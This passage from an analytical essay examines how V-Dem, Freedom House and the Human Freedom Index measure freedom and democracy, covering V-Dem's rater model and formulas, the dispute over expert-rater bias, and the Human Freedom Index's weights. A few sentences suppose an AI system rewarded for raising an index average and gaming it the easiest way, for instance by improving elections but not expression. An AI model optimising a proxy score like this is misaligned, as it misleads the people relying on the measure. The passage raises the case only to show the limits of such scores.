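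Pr(answer = k) = F((upper threshold − z) / σ) − F((lower threshold − z) / σ).

The thresholds are the expert's own borders above and below answer k, and σ is the typical size of the expert's errors. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed error falls below a given value. The top answer has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1.

Suppose a country's true level is 1 and two experts, each with a typical error of 0.5, rate it. The lenient expert answers 4 if the level seems above 0.5, and the strict expert does so only if it seems above 1.5. The formula gives the lenient expert an 84 per cent chance of answering 4 and the strict expert a 16 per cent chance, though both judge the country equally well. Once the model has estimated their thresholds from vignettes and other shared cases, it treats a 4 from the strict expert as evidence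 of a higher level than a 4 from the lenient one.

The model represents an expert's reliability with σ, the typical size of their errors. If the country's true level falls from 1 to 0, the lenient expert's chance of answering 4 drops from 84 to 16 per cent. For an expert with the same threshold but a typical error of 2.5, it drops only from 58 to 42 per cent. That expert's answers are weaker evidence of the country's true level, so the model gives them less weight. The model estimates reliability largely from how well an expert's answers fit those of other experts, so an expert who is right when the others are wrong will look unreliable.

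The model estimates levels, thresholds and error sizes together by simulation, which yields 1,800 plausible values of z for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as its best estimate, along with the narrowest range that holds 68 per cent of the values. The range widens when experts disagree or when only a few have rated the case. It is also less inclusive than the more familiar 95 per cent interval. Even if the model is right, about one true value in three will lie outside it.

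Experts often give the same rating for decades, and counting each year separately would make them look extremely reliable. The model therefore treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation.

The ratings alone don't determine the estimates, because too few experts rate more than one country. Pemstein and colleagues tried the usual remedy of assuming at the outset that every country is about average. This pulled the Netherlands' estimate down towards the middle, and it even fell in 2013–14, the only period in which all the country's raters agreed that there were no political killings. The current model starts instead from the average of each country's own ratings, weighted by the experts' confidence, and adjusts it where experts' ratings of the same cases show that some are strict or lenient.

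The correction is sensible, but where experts have rated few of the same cases, the estimate stays close to an ordinary average, and differences in standards between countries stay in the data. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out problems in comparing countries.

The estimates also change between releases because experts revise old ratings and new experts join. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns that comparing absolute values across releases can mislead, and that an index score can be interpreted only by comparison with scores for other countries or years on the same index. A developer who tests a language model against V-Dem therefore has to record the release used.

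### What more experts would not fix

The model can correct for differences between raters, but it can do little about errors they all share, because these produce no disagreement to detect. Pemstein and colleagues say that it "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model probably couldn't adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time. The same problem would arise if the raters were language models that had learned the same errors from the same text.

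V-Dem has checked whether experts' personal traits predict their ratings. Its questionnaire covers sex, age, education, employment and views about democracy, among other things. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin mattered consistently, and that domestic experts judged more harshly. This is good evidence against some obvious suspicions, such as that foreign experts are harsher. But the check compares experts with one another, so it can't reveal an outlook that nearly all of them share, and most of them are academics.

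Agreement among experts also cannot show that independent courts should raise a freedom score. V-Dem calculates its published margins of error on the assumption that it has chosen the right concept, indicators and formula, so they don't reflect doubt about those choices.

V-Dem combines its ten indicators of equality before the law and individual liberty by factor analysis, a method that estimates one underlying quantity to explain why indicators rise and fall together. Indicators that move closely with the rest get more weight, so the weights come from the data and nobody chose them. V-Dem reports an unexplained variance of 0.26 for access to justice and 0.59 for freedom of religion, so access to justice has more influence on the result. The weights reflect which freedoms tend to go together, and a believer who values freedom of worship above all others has no reason to accept them as a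 measure of importance.

### Multiplying and adding

V-Dem's researchers write the formulas themselves above the level of factor analysis. They had to choose between two views of a concept with several parts. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori held that every defining attribute is necessary. On that view, researchers should multiply the parts, so that a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. If the parts can stand in for one another, researchers should add them, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

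Coppedge and colleagues think both views have merit. Universal suffrage is worth little if opposition candidates can't stand. But Switzerland before 1971, when women couldn't vote in federal elections, was still less undemocratic than Mussolini's Italy, because people without the vote could organise, protest and read independent media. With no strong reason to prefer either rule, the researchers give each half the weight:

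V-Dem's Electoral Democracy index is the mean of two numbers, the product and the weighted average of five scores for elected officials, suffrage, elections, association and expression. In the weighted average, elections, association and expression each have a weight of one quarter, while elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of one eighth.

The five components, each scored from 0 to 1, measure whether the people in power hold elected office, how much of the population can vote, how clean the elections are, how free people are to associate, and how free they are to express themselves. In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of any other component because a country can do well on them by meeting formal requirements.

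A country that lets only half its people vote but is perfect in every other way would score 0.94 by addition alone and 0.50 by multiplication alone. The official formula averages the two, giving 0.72. Because of the multiplication, the effect of improving one freedom depends on the others. A rise of 0.1 in freedom of expression adds 0.0625 to the index if the other four components are perfect, but only 0.0125 if any of them is zero.

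The index can also lag behind events. V-Dem scores indicators such as electoral fraud only in election years, and it notes that this limited how far the Electoral index for the United States could fall in 2025.

The Liberal Democracy index combines the electoral score, P, with the liberal component, L:

Liberal Democracy index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L.

The formula again gives half the weight to a sum and half to a product. The researchers chose the exponent 1.585 so that a hypothetical country with an electoral score (P) of 0.5, roughly the minimum for an electoral democracy, and a perfect liberal component (L = 1) would score 0.5 overall. With L = 1, the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × P^1.585, which equals 0.5 when P is 0.5 because 0.5^1.585 is about one third.

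Suppose two invented countries, C and D, both strengthen their courts and legal protections enough to raise the liberal component from 0.5 to 0.6.

| | Electoral score | Liberal index before | Liberal index after | Gain | Gain if the index were the average of P and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 0.8 | 0.476 | 0.536 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Country D | 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.193 | 0.029 | 0.050 |

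The same reform adds about twice as much in C as in D. This reflects the view that rights and checks on the executive contribute more to liberal democracy once a country has reasonably free elections. Coppedge and colleagues cite a body of literature for this view.

It is much harder to defend as a claim about freedom. Prisoners gain as much when a dictatorship stops torturing them as when an elected government does, and those under the dictatorship may have needed the change more because they couldn't vote the torturers out. But an AI system rewarded for raising the world average of this index would get twice as much reward for the reform in C. Simple addition would treat the two reforms equally, but it would also let good courts make up for a rigged election.

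The mild unelected ruler's country shows how much the multiplication matters. With no elections, it scores zero for elected officials, suffrage and clean elections. Even with full marks for association and expression, its electoral score is 0.25. Combining that with a liberal component of 0.33 gives a Liberal Democracy score of 0.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The same country could get 76 points out of 100 by Freedom House's method. Both publishers value elections, but Freedom House adds up the points for its questions, so losing the election points leaves the civil liberties points intact.

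Knutsen and colleagues repeat an older criticism, by the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen, that Freedom House uses simple aggregation rules without justifying them. V-Dem justifies its rules, but a negative libertarian can follow the justification and still reject 0.13 as a measure of how free these people are.

### How much the formula matters

Coppedge and colleagues compared the official Electoral index with five alternatives: multiplication alone, addition alone, double weight on the product, double weight on the sum, and a version whose sum counts suffrage six times as much as each other component. The official scores correlate with the alternatives at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The main difference is that the average score falls as multiplication gets more weight.

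The test suggests that any of these formulas for the Electoral index would probably separate very democratic countries from very undemocratic ones in much the same way. But even with such high correlations, many countries with close scores could change order, as two more invented countries show.

| | Addition only | Multiplication only | Official formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country E: 0.8 on all five components | 0.800 | 0.328 | 0.564 |
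| Country F: 0.3 on expression, 1 on the other four | 0.825 | 0.300 | 0.563 |

F scores higher than E under addition and lower under multiplication, while the official formula gives them almost the same score. The choice of formula also determines whether both countries fall above or below a fixed cut-off such as 0.5.

The correlations are high because the components tend to rise and fall together in existing countries. An AI system that tried to raise the index in the easiest way could break that pattern, for instance by improving elections but not freedom of expression, and the formulas' scores could then differ far more than they do now. The published comparison also covers only the Electoral index, so it doesn't show how much the Liberal index depends on its exponent or its product term.

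The Electoral index also correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's political rights scores and at 0.85 with Polity. Coppedge and colleagues put limited trust in such comparisons, partly because they doubt the validity of the older indices. All these indices reward competitive elections, so their agreement is not evidence that elections should count in a measure of freedom.

Researchers also choose weights when they average countries into a world score. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) averages the same Liberal Democracy scores in several ways. If every country counts equally, the world average is 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level. If countries count by population, it is 30 per cent below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. If they count by economic output, it is at its lowest in over 50 years. The report's executive summary leads with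 the population-weighted result, which suits a reader who cares about people more than governments, but it makes India and China count for far more than dozens of small states.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, measures many attributes of democracy but does not combine them into one index, according to its *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026). V-Dem's users can also avoid a single index, because V-Dem publishes every component separately. Coppedge and colleagues compare their data to a Lego set and expect other researchers to take it apart and rebuild it.

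## The dispute over whether expert raters are biased

If all of V-Dem's experts changed their standards together, the scores would show a change that never happened. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the American political scientists Little and Meng argued that something like this may have happened around the world. They wrote that democracy has declined in the indices that rely on expert judgement, but hardly at all by measures that need little judgement. The journal also published replies from V-Dem's researchers, Freedom House and others. The dispute was about democracy, but the same doubt applies to any freedom score that comes from experts.

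### What the factual measures show

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective in this sense, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair overall is not, because experts have to judge, for example, whether the faults were "largely unintentional". On a typical V-Dem question, experts' ratings of the same case differ from their average by 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, or almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 4.

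They gathered factual indicators from existing datasets and focused on elections. Leaders who ban rivals, control the media or put loyalists in charge of counting votes usually do so to stay in power. If more leaders were succeeding at this, incumbents should be losing less often.

| Measure | Years | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent party loses the election | 1980–2020 | Rose until about 2000, no clear trend since |
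| Winner's share of votes or seats | From 1980 | Generally fell |
| Several parties may compete, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1980–2020 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders try to evade term limits | 2000–2018 | 60 of 234 tried and 34 succeeded, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | 1992–2021 | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | 1992–2021 | Falling since about 2008 |

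Only the jailing of journalists clearly worsened. The fall in murders is hard to interpret because some governments may have switched to jailing their critics.

Little and Meng also averaged twelve of their factual indicators, leaving out the figures on journalists. This average rose slowly after 2000 and was close to its record high in 2020, while V-Dem's Electoral index and Freedom House's scores fell modestly. If countries are weighted by population, the average falls from about 2018, but that result depends heavily on India and China.

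Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic. They doubt the world average, which a few mistakes can move. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their response to critics, gives a rough calculation. If experts wrongly marked down 10 of the world's 200 or so countries by a fifth of the scale, the average would fall by 0.2 × 10/200, or 0.01. An article arguing that even one country was wrongly scored would need a lot of evidence, so errors of this size could easily go unnoticed.

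None of the factual data extend past 2021. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*, V-Dem found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. Six of the ten countries new to that group are in Europe and North America.

### Drifting raters or subtler autocrats

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap, which could both be partly right. One is that raters' standards have changed over time. In their model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in the raters' shared bias. If the lenient expert in the earlier example became as strict as the other over ten years, that expert would be much less likely to give an unchanged country the top rating.

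Experts' standards might drift because they read more about democratic decline than they used to. *New York Times* articles mentioning "democratic backsliding" or "democratic erosion" became much more common in the 2010s. Phones and social media also make abuses easier to discover, so an expert may see more of them even if governments commit no more than before. Polity, the older academic index, looks like a case of drift. It lowered the United States from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election and to 5 in 2020. Even the 8 is below the score it gives the country for the years before women could vote.

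If all countries' scores drifted down by the same amount, their order in any one year would stay the same, so the drift would barely affect a tester who sorts countries by their 2025 scores. But a tester whose answer key included a worldwide decline since 2012 as a fact would mark down a model that correctly described this dispute.

The other explanation is that autocrats have become subtler. A leader who once banned opposition parties may now get a friend to buy the television stations. An expert would notice this, but it wouldn't change a count of legal parties. Little and Meng reply that leaders aren't winning more elections by larger margins, as they should be if they had become better at such tactics.

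That reply assumes incumbents are about as popular as they used to be. If they have become less popular and make up for it with manipulation, they could keep losing at the same rate while elections become less fair. Little and Meng raise this possibility themselves and say they know of no evidence for it.

Their test also provides weaker evidence about freedom than about democracy. A person jailed for criticising the government is less free whether or not the government wins the next election. Stable turnover is good evidence that leaders have not entrenched themselves, but only indirect evidence about censorship, policing or freedom of worship.

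### What the factual measures leave out

Freedom House made much the same point in its reply. Its scores for elections improved slightly between 2006 and 2015. The decline came mostly from lower scores for free expression, the rule of law and the freedom to organise. Freedom House also warned against relying on counts of murdered journalists. In Russia, killings fell from 31 in the earlier period to six after 2010, which would suggest that press freedom improved, although independent Russian media now operate only from abroad.

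Freedom House responded to the charge of drift by citing its rule that only real events justify a change of score. But analysts still have to judge whether an event is serious enough, and that standard could drift too. Better reporting would also give them more events to cite.

In a longer reply, Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers argue that elected leaders now tend to weaken democracy gradually, through the courts, the press and civil society, so a measure built mainly on elections will miss much of the damage. They also argue that the factual measures involve judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng use, two coders working on the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, and only 58 per cent on the worst question.

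Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't make an indicator valid. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a measure that calls a country democratic if its official name includes the word "democratic". Everyone would give the same scores, but North Korea would count as a democracy. A factual indicator can also become less accurate over time. Researchers have looked for election fraud by checking whether certain digits appear too often in the reported results, but officials who learn of the test can choose their false numbers more carefully.

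They then examine the twelve-indicator average country by country. China gets a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and its score falls to 0.75 only after it abolishes presidential term limits. The score is based on only four indicators, all easy to satisfy. Turkey's highest score, 0.95, is for 1980, the year of a military coup.

Little and Meng answer that they had warned readers not to use the average as a democracy score for single countries, because it is meant only to summarise trends. That is a fair defence against the charge that they misjudged China, but the example still weakens their case. An indicator on which China had the maximum score for 35 years could hardly have registered a decline there, and a world average built from many such indicators will tend to look stable. This objection doesn't apply to their best evidence, which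 is how often incumbents lose.

Missing data could also hide a decline. Knutsen and colleagues find that 43 per cent of the yearly country records lack at least a quarter of the twelve indicators, and that countries with gaps were more likely to be declining. But they measure that decline with V-Dem's own index, so someone who distrusts the index has little reason to accept the second finding.

In their response, Little and Meng say that none of their critics disputes the main finding, that electoral competition had not declined. They are also puzzled that V-Dem's researchers criticize the distinction between objective and subjective indicators, because V-Dem makes the same distinction. Its codebook separates variables that are "factual in nature" from those that country experts rate, and its measurement model assumes that only the experts' ratings contain random error.

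The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In V-Dem's data, election indicators are the least likely to have fallen, while indicators of expression, censorship and civil society are among the most likely. The factual measures also show stable elections and more journalists in jail. Much of the gap between the averages therefore comes from the choice of how much weight each gives to elections and to civil liberties. Drift may explain some of the rest.

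### Have V-Dem's raters become stricter?

Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs of drift, which they call "bad-vibes bias". They reason that if all the experts had become gloomier, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. This is evidence against a large drift but not against a small one, because a slight change in standards would alter ratings only in countries already near the border between two answers.

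Another test looks at how experts revise their old ratings, which they can do each year. An expert who had become gloomier might decide that the earlier ratings were too generous. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases and found that less than 1.4 per cent of experts changed their scores for any of the 23 indicators behind the Electoral index, and that these changes did not lean towards pessimism.

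The result is less reassuring than it looks. Drift creates a false decline when experts judge new years more strictly but don't revise the old ratings, and nearly all of them left the old ratings unchanged. An expert who applied a stricter standard to every year would lower the whole series and create no false decline. Little and Meng welcome these tests but say that none of them directly examines the kind of bias they proposed.

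The most direct test so far is a survey experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, reported by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. Of these experts, 88 per cent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68 per cent expected it to decline over the next. Those who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country, but either view could have influenced the other. Someone who watches one country deteriorate may assume that others are deteriorating too.

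To separate the two, the researchers randomized the order of the questions. About half the experts answered the question about world democracy first, so they had it in mind when they judged their own country. The others judged their own country first. Everyone also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, which world democracy should not affect. On the scale below, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

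| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World democracy first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference for democracy could be due to chance, but the difference for restaurants was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about the world's troubles can make experts gloomier about local matters outside their expertise, but not about democracy, which they know well.

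The figures don't establish that contrast. An appendix to the paper reports that the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with the same effect on both. The survey was also too small to detect a modest bias reliably. If the question order had lowered the democracy answers by 0.05, a survey this size would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time. It would have detected an effect of 0.10 almost nine times in ten, so the experiment does count against a large effect.

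Changing the order of two questions also only weakly imitates ten years of alarming news. It gave the experts no new information, and nearly all of them already believed in a global decline. Meng herself raised this concern before the survey, and the paper acknowledges it.

About 20 per cent of the eligible experts took part. The low response rate doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups, because the order of the questions was random. It matters more for the 88 per cent figure, since experts who worry about democracy may be keener to answer questions about it. The researchers found that participants and non-participants had rated their countries similarly, but they couldn't compare their opinions about the world.

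Five of the six researchers had also signed V-Dem's reply to Little and Meng, and V-Dem's institute published the study, so they had a stake in the result. They registered most of the analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to change them later, and they took advice from both critics. The appendices also report several results that weaken their case.

The study also compares the experts' opinions with the ratings they had given V-Dem. For the indicators in the Liberal Democracy index, it measures how far each expert's ratings moved between 2012 and 2023, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among experts on the same country, the difference between the gloomiest and the most hopeful view of the world corresponded to a difference of 0.09 on this scale, which Marquardt and colleagues call small.

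The association between experts' pessimism and their ratings is small compared with the full scale, but so is the decline it might explain. The experts' average view of the world was 0.18, which is 0.32 below neutral. Multiplying that gap by the association of 0.09 gives about 0.03, which matches the average fall in their ratings on these indicators. If the association were entirely causal, pessimism could account for the whole average decline in this sample. It probably isn't, because seeing more decline at home may also make an expert gloomier about the world. An effect of this size couldn't explain a collapse in a single country, but the study doesn't rule out that pessimism produced a good part of the small average decline.

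### Raters' politics and nationality

Even if raters' standards don't drift over time, raters might share a constant political outlook. There is little evidence on this. Knutsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of V-Dem's corruption ratings. It found that experts who favoured free markets were no more likely to rate free-market economies as clean, and that strong supporters of liberal democracy did not favour liberal countries. This is useful evidence about corruption ratings, but a rater's politics seem more likely to affect answers to questions such as whether the media are biased.

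More is known about American political scientists in general. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues use surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors threats to American democracy. Most of these researchers belong to the group, which asks political scientists and the public whether the United States meets 30 democratic standards, such as fraud-free elections and independent courts. The experts' answers consistently resembled those of Democrats, with a correlation of about 0.80. Their agreement with Republicans was moderate, but it fell sharply from late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, then partly recovered in late 2022.

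The surveys don't ask the experts which party they support, but American academics lean heavily Democratic. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues note that the pattern could also arise if Democrats judged the 30 standards more accurately than Republicans did. Bias and accuracy may both play a part, and the correlation can't separate their effects.

These experts rated American democracy about 10 points out of 100 higher than the public did, so they were not especially pessimistic. In a 2023 survey, political scientists whom V-Dem had invited to be raters scored 12 of 13 countries higher than colleagues it had not invited did, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to recruit unusually pessimistic political scientists, but this comparison can't show whether the profession as a whole is too pessimistic.

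Forecasts are a rare case in which expert judgments can be checked against events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little worked with Bright Line Watch to compare political scientists' past predictions about American democracy with what happened. Experts overestimated the probability of bad events, but their combined forecasts were "remarkably accurate" once adjusted for this pessimism, according to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025). Bright Line Watch now makes such an adjustment, for example in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* Nobody can correct V-Dem's ratings in the same way, because no later event shows what a country's score should have been. Experts who exaggerate future dangers may still judge present conditions soberly.

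Nationality has a clearer effect than politics, though researchers disagree about its direction. V-Dem's own check found that domestic experts were harsher than foreign ones. But Bush and Platas (2025) analysed V-Dem's data and a survey of experts on Uganda in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, and found that nationals mostly gave higher ratings than foreigners. They found some support for three explanations: nationals have different information, favour their own country, or have a different idea of democracy.

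The last explanation is a problem for any index that combines raters' scores. If a Ugandan and a foreign expert disagree because they mean different things by democracy, neither has made a mistake, and a single combined score hides a contested assumption about what democracy means. V-Dem reduces this risk by asking about specific matters such as political killings, which leave less room for rival definitions than democracy as a whole.

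### Objectivity as fit with research

Crasnow thinks that both sides of the dispute rely on too narrow an idea of objectivity. Objectivity can describe people who keep their feelings out of their judgements, methods that reliably lead to correct results, or accounts that get something right about the world. Little and Meng worry about whether the raters are objective, and V-Dem responds by pointing to its methods, but neither settles whether a measure gets democracy right.

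Crasnow proposes "coherence objectivity", which holds that a measure is objective to the extent that it fits with established theory, with what researchers observe and with the purposes of their work. Crasnow's model is the history of the thermometer, as told by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Scientists began with the unreliable sensation of heat and built crude instruments. They used the results to improve their theories, then used the theories to build better instruments. The theories and instruments together became steadily more dependable, even though no step was beyond doubt.

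Political scientists could improve measures of democracy in the same way. One of their best-known findings is that democracies do not go to war with each other. Crasnow argues that if a new index classified two warring countries as democracies, its makers would have to give their colleagues a convincing explanation.

By this standard, a count of lost elections isn't automatically better than an expert's judgement. The standard also lets critics discuss values openly. Crasnow observes that most researchers in the field come from Western democracies and treat democracy as good, usually without saying so. She doesn't claim that her argument vindicates V-Dem.

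But people who reject a practice have little reason to accept an index because it fits that practice. Defenders of negative liberty who admire the mild unelected ruler's country can agree that V-Dem's index fits democratic theory perfectly and still call it a poor measure of freedom, because they dispute the theory. Free-market economists could build an equally coherent body of research around an index of economic freedom, and judging each index by its fit with a practice gives no way to choose between the two.

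The finding that democracies rarely fight one another doesn't settle the dispute either. If researchers prefer indices that preserve this finding, the fact that it still holds is weaker evidence that they have measured democracy correctly. Even if the finding is true, it shows only that the index identifies countries that keep the peace with one another, not that their people are free.

The comparison with temperature is weakest here. Someone who rejects the physics of heat can still see water boil and use a thermometer to cook. Similarly, if a liberty index predicts things doubters already care about, such as whether a newspaper will still be publishing next year or whether a prisoner will get a trial, they have reason to use it as a forecast. But they could still reject its ranking of countries by freedom.

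## The Human Freedom Index: freedom as the absence of coercion

Freedom House and V-Dem score countries higher for competitive elections, but the *Human Freedom Index* leaves elections out and includes taxes, tariffs and inflation. Its publishers, Cato and Fraser, take their data from outside sources instead of recruiting experts to rate countries, although many of those sources rely on expert ratings themselves.

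### Twelve categories of equal weight

*The Human Freedom Index 2025* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and scores freedom in 2023. It rates 41 indicators of personal freedom and 46 of economic freedom from 0 to 10, combines them into 12 categories, and averages the categories. The economic indicators come from a separate yearly report, *Economic Freedom of the World* (Lawson, Murphy and colleagues, 2025).

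The two-year lag matters when policy changes fast. The 2023 scores predate President Trump's 2025 tariffs. Randall (2026) reports in *Global economic freedom edges up, but pandemic damage lingers* that US economic scores are set to fall.

Seven of the 12 categories concern personal freedom and five concern economic freedom, so economic freedom counts for a little less than half of the index. It counted for half until the 2021 edition, when the publishers changed the weights. The table assumes that before then they divided each group's weight evenly among its categories.

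| | Weight now | Weight before the 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law; security and safety (each) | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Movement; religion; association; expression; relationships (each) | 8.3% | 5% |
| Size of government; legal system and property rights; sound money; trade; regulation (each) | 8.3% | 10% |
| All personal freedom | 58.3% | 50% |
| All economic freedom | 41.7% | 50% |

Under the old weights, the size of government counted twice as much as freedom of expression. Now they count equally.

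Vásquez and colleagues give two reasons for weighting the five economic categories as heavily as the five specific personal freedoms. Most people spend much of their lives earning a living, and people who don't depend on the state for a job or a home can more easily oppose it. For the second reason, Vásquez and colleagues quote Hayek on the extreme case, a country where the state is the only employer and dissenters starve. Both reasons support giving economic freedom substantial weight, but neither justifies a weight of exactly five twelfths. The second also risks counting a benefit twice, because if economic freedom makes people readier to criticise their government, the score for expression should already reflect that.

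Scores for economic and personal freedom correlate at 0.67, but some countries rank much higher on one than the other. Bahrain ranks 43rd for economic freedom and 156th for personal freedom, while Argentina ranks 159th and 37th.

The Human Freedom Index accepts that "reasonable people can disagree" about the weights, and invites readers to try others. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of some pairs of countries. Poland scores 8.44 for personal freedom and 6.80 for economic freedom, and ranks 48th. Singapore scores 7.19 and 8.50, and ranks 51st. If the weight on economic freedom rose from 41.7 to just over 42.4 per cent, Singapore would overtake Poland.

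The categories divide into components, and some components divide again, so an indicator's weight depends on where the index places it. The next table assumes complete data and unweighted averages at every level.

| | Share of the index | Effect of moving from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide rate | 4.2% | 0.42 |
| Top tax rates | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| Journalists killed or jailed | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| Torture | 0.6% | 0.06 |
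| Military conscription | 0.3% | 0.03 |

Torture gets so little weight because it is one of seven items under "disappearances, conflicts, and terrorism", though the treatment of suspects also affects the rule of law score. Conscription is one of seven items under labour market regulation, next to the minimum wage and the cost of dismissing workers. If freedom is the absence of coercion, forcing someone into the army for two years is a clear violation. Yet conscription gets less than a fifth of the weight of top tax rates, and it's hard to believe that anyone intended this.

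### What counts as coercion

Vásquez and colleagues hold that only people can take away someone's freedom, and that they do so by coercion. In their view, a mountain range doesn't make anyone unfree, and neither does a person who declines to cooperate. They also argue that providing income or housing by taking from others coerces whoever has to pay.

Measuring negative liberty requires deciding whose interference counts, so the Human Freedom Index oversimplifies when it says that negative liberty "comes in only one flavor" while positive liberty means different things to different people. The index says it mostly measures official restrictions, but it also includes murder, terrorism and female genital mutilation, which private people commit. It includes the rule of law too, on the ground that other freedoms mean little without it, and quotes John Locke's remark that a free person is not "subject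 to the arbitrary Will of another". That remark closely matches the republican view of freedom. The categories for the rule of law and the legal system, which together make up a sixth of the index, therefore reflect some of what republicans care about.

The Human Freedom Index includes freedom of speech and assembly but excludes democracy, and it gives two reasons. A majority without limits on its power can oppress people. And researchers can't discover which form of government best protects freedom if the definition of freedom already includes one.

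The second reason is a good one. The *Human Freedom Index* leaves elections out, so it comes closer than Freedom House's scores to allowing a test of whether liberal democracy best secures freedom. Vásquez and colleagues removed the civil liberties scores from a democracy index by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and found that what remained had a correlation of 0.88 with the *Human Freedom Index*.

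The index doesn't completely separate freedom from democracy, though. One component covers barriers to political parties, party bans and the independence of the opposition. The economic half lowers a country's score if the army interferes in politics, partly because the army is unelected. The Economist Intelligence Unit also supplies ratings for several indicators in the freedom index, so the two measures being compared share a rater. The correlation still supports a strong link between democracy and these freedoms, but the measures are less independent than it suggests, and the *Human Freedom Index* says the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

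The country with the mild unelected ruler would score 9.8 out of 10 on the Human Freedom Index if the ruler banned all opposition parties but the country had full marks on everything else. Rule by decree should also lower its marks for the rule of law and the legal system. Even if it lost half the marks in both categories, it would score 8.96 and rank fourth in the world, behind Switzerland, Denmark and New Zealand. The same country could get 76 out of 100 from Freedom House and 0.13 out of 1 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy index.

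### Abortion, guns and drugs

People who want less coercion disagree about several liberties, including abortion. None of the index's 87 indicators concerns abortion or the right to own a gun.

The Human Freedom Index omits the prohibition of drugs and alcohol because Vásquez and colleagues, who wanted to include it, found no reliable data for enough countries. A lack of data may also explain why the index omits gun rights, since the Cato Institute does count them where it has the figures. Its *Freedom in the 50 States* (2026), which ranks American states, has a category called "firearm freedom". It also has categories for medical and recreational freedom, but none named for abortion.

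Leaving out abortion gives it a weight of zero, so two countries that differ only in their abortion laws get the same score, which neither side of that dispute would accept. But it also means the publishers don't have to decide which law is freer, as Freedom House does when its checklist treats criminalising abortion as a restriction. For a developer who wants to avoid contested priors, the omission is probably the lesser problem, provided the user knows about it. A system that cited the index as a complete account of women's freedom would mislead people, since the Human Freedom Index says its five indicators on women "surely fall short" of one.

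The family law indicators measure whether women and men have equal rights, not whether either is free. By the published rule, a country gets the full score of 10 for divorce if women can start and complete one on the same terms as men. A country that forbade divorce to everyone would seem to qualify. Likewise, a law that forced parents to leave equal shares to sons and daughters would get full marks for inheritance, although it overrides the parents' wishes. Equality before the law is reasonable to measure, but it goes beyond the absence of coercion.

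### Why public spending lowers the score

The most disputed category is the size of government. It has five components, and a bigger role for the state lowers the score on each.

| Component | Scores 10 | Scores 0 | Denmark's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share of all consumption | 6% or less | 40% or more | 2.0 |
| Transfers and subsidies, as a share of GDP | 0.5% or less | 37.2% or more | 5.3 |
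| Government's share of all investment | 15% or less | 50% or more | 10.0 |
| Top tax rates on income and wages | Below 21% | 70% or more | 2.5 |
| State ownership of assets (V-Dem's rating) | Least | Most | 7.2 |

For the first three, the score falls in a straight line between the two limits:

score = 10 × (upper limit − country's figure) / (upper limit − lower limit).

A country that spent 20 per cent of GDP on transfers, such as pensions and benefits, would score 10 × (37.2 − 20) / (37.2 − 0.5), or 4.7. The tax score depends on both the top rate and the income at which it starts. The Fraser Institute's *Economic Freedom of the World 2025 Appendix* (2025) gives 3 points to a top rate between 46 and 51 per cent if it starts at an income below $25,000, in 1983 dollars, and 5 points if it starts at $50,000 or more.

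Vásquez and colleagues justify the category in one sentence, arguing that more government spending, taxation and ownership "crowds out individual choice". People who pay less tax decide how to spend more of their income. If people have a right to their pre-tax income, the scoring follows from the definition of freedom as the absence of coercion.

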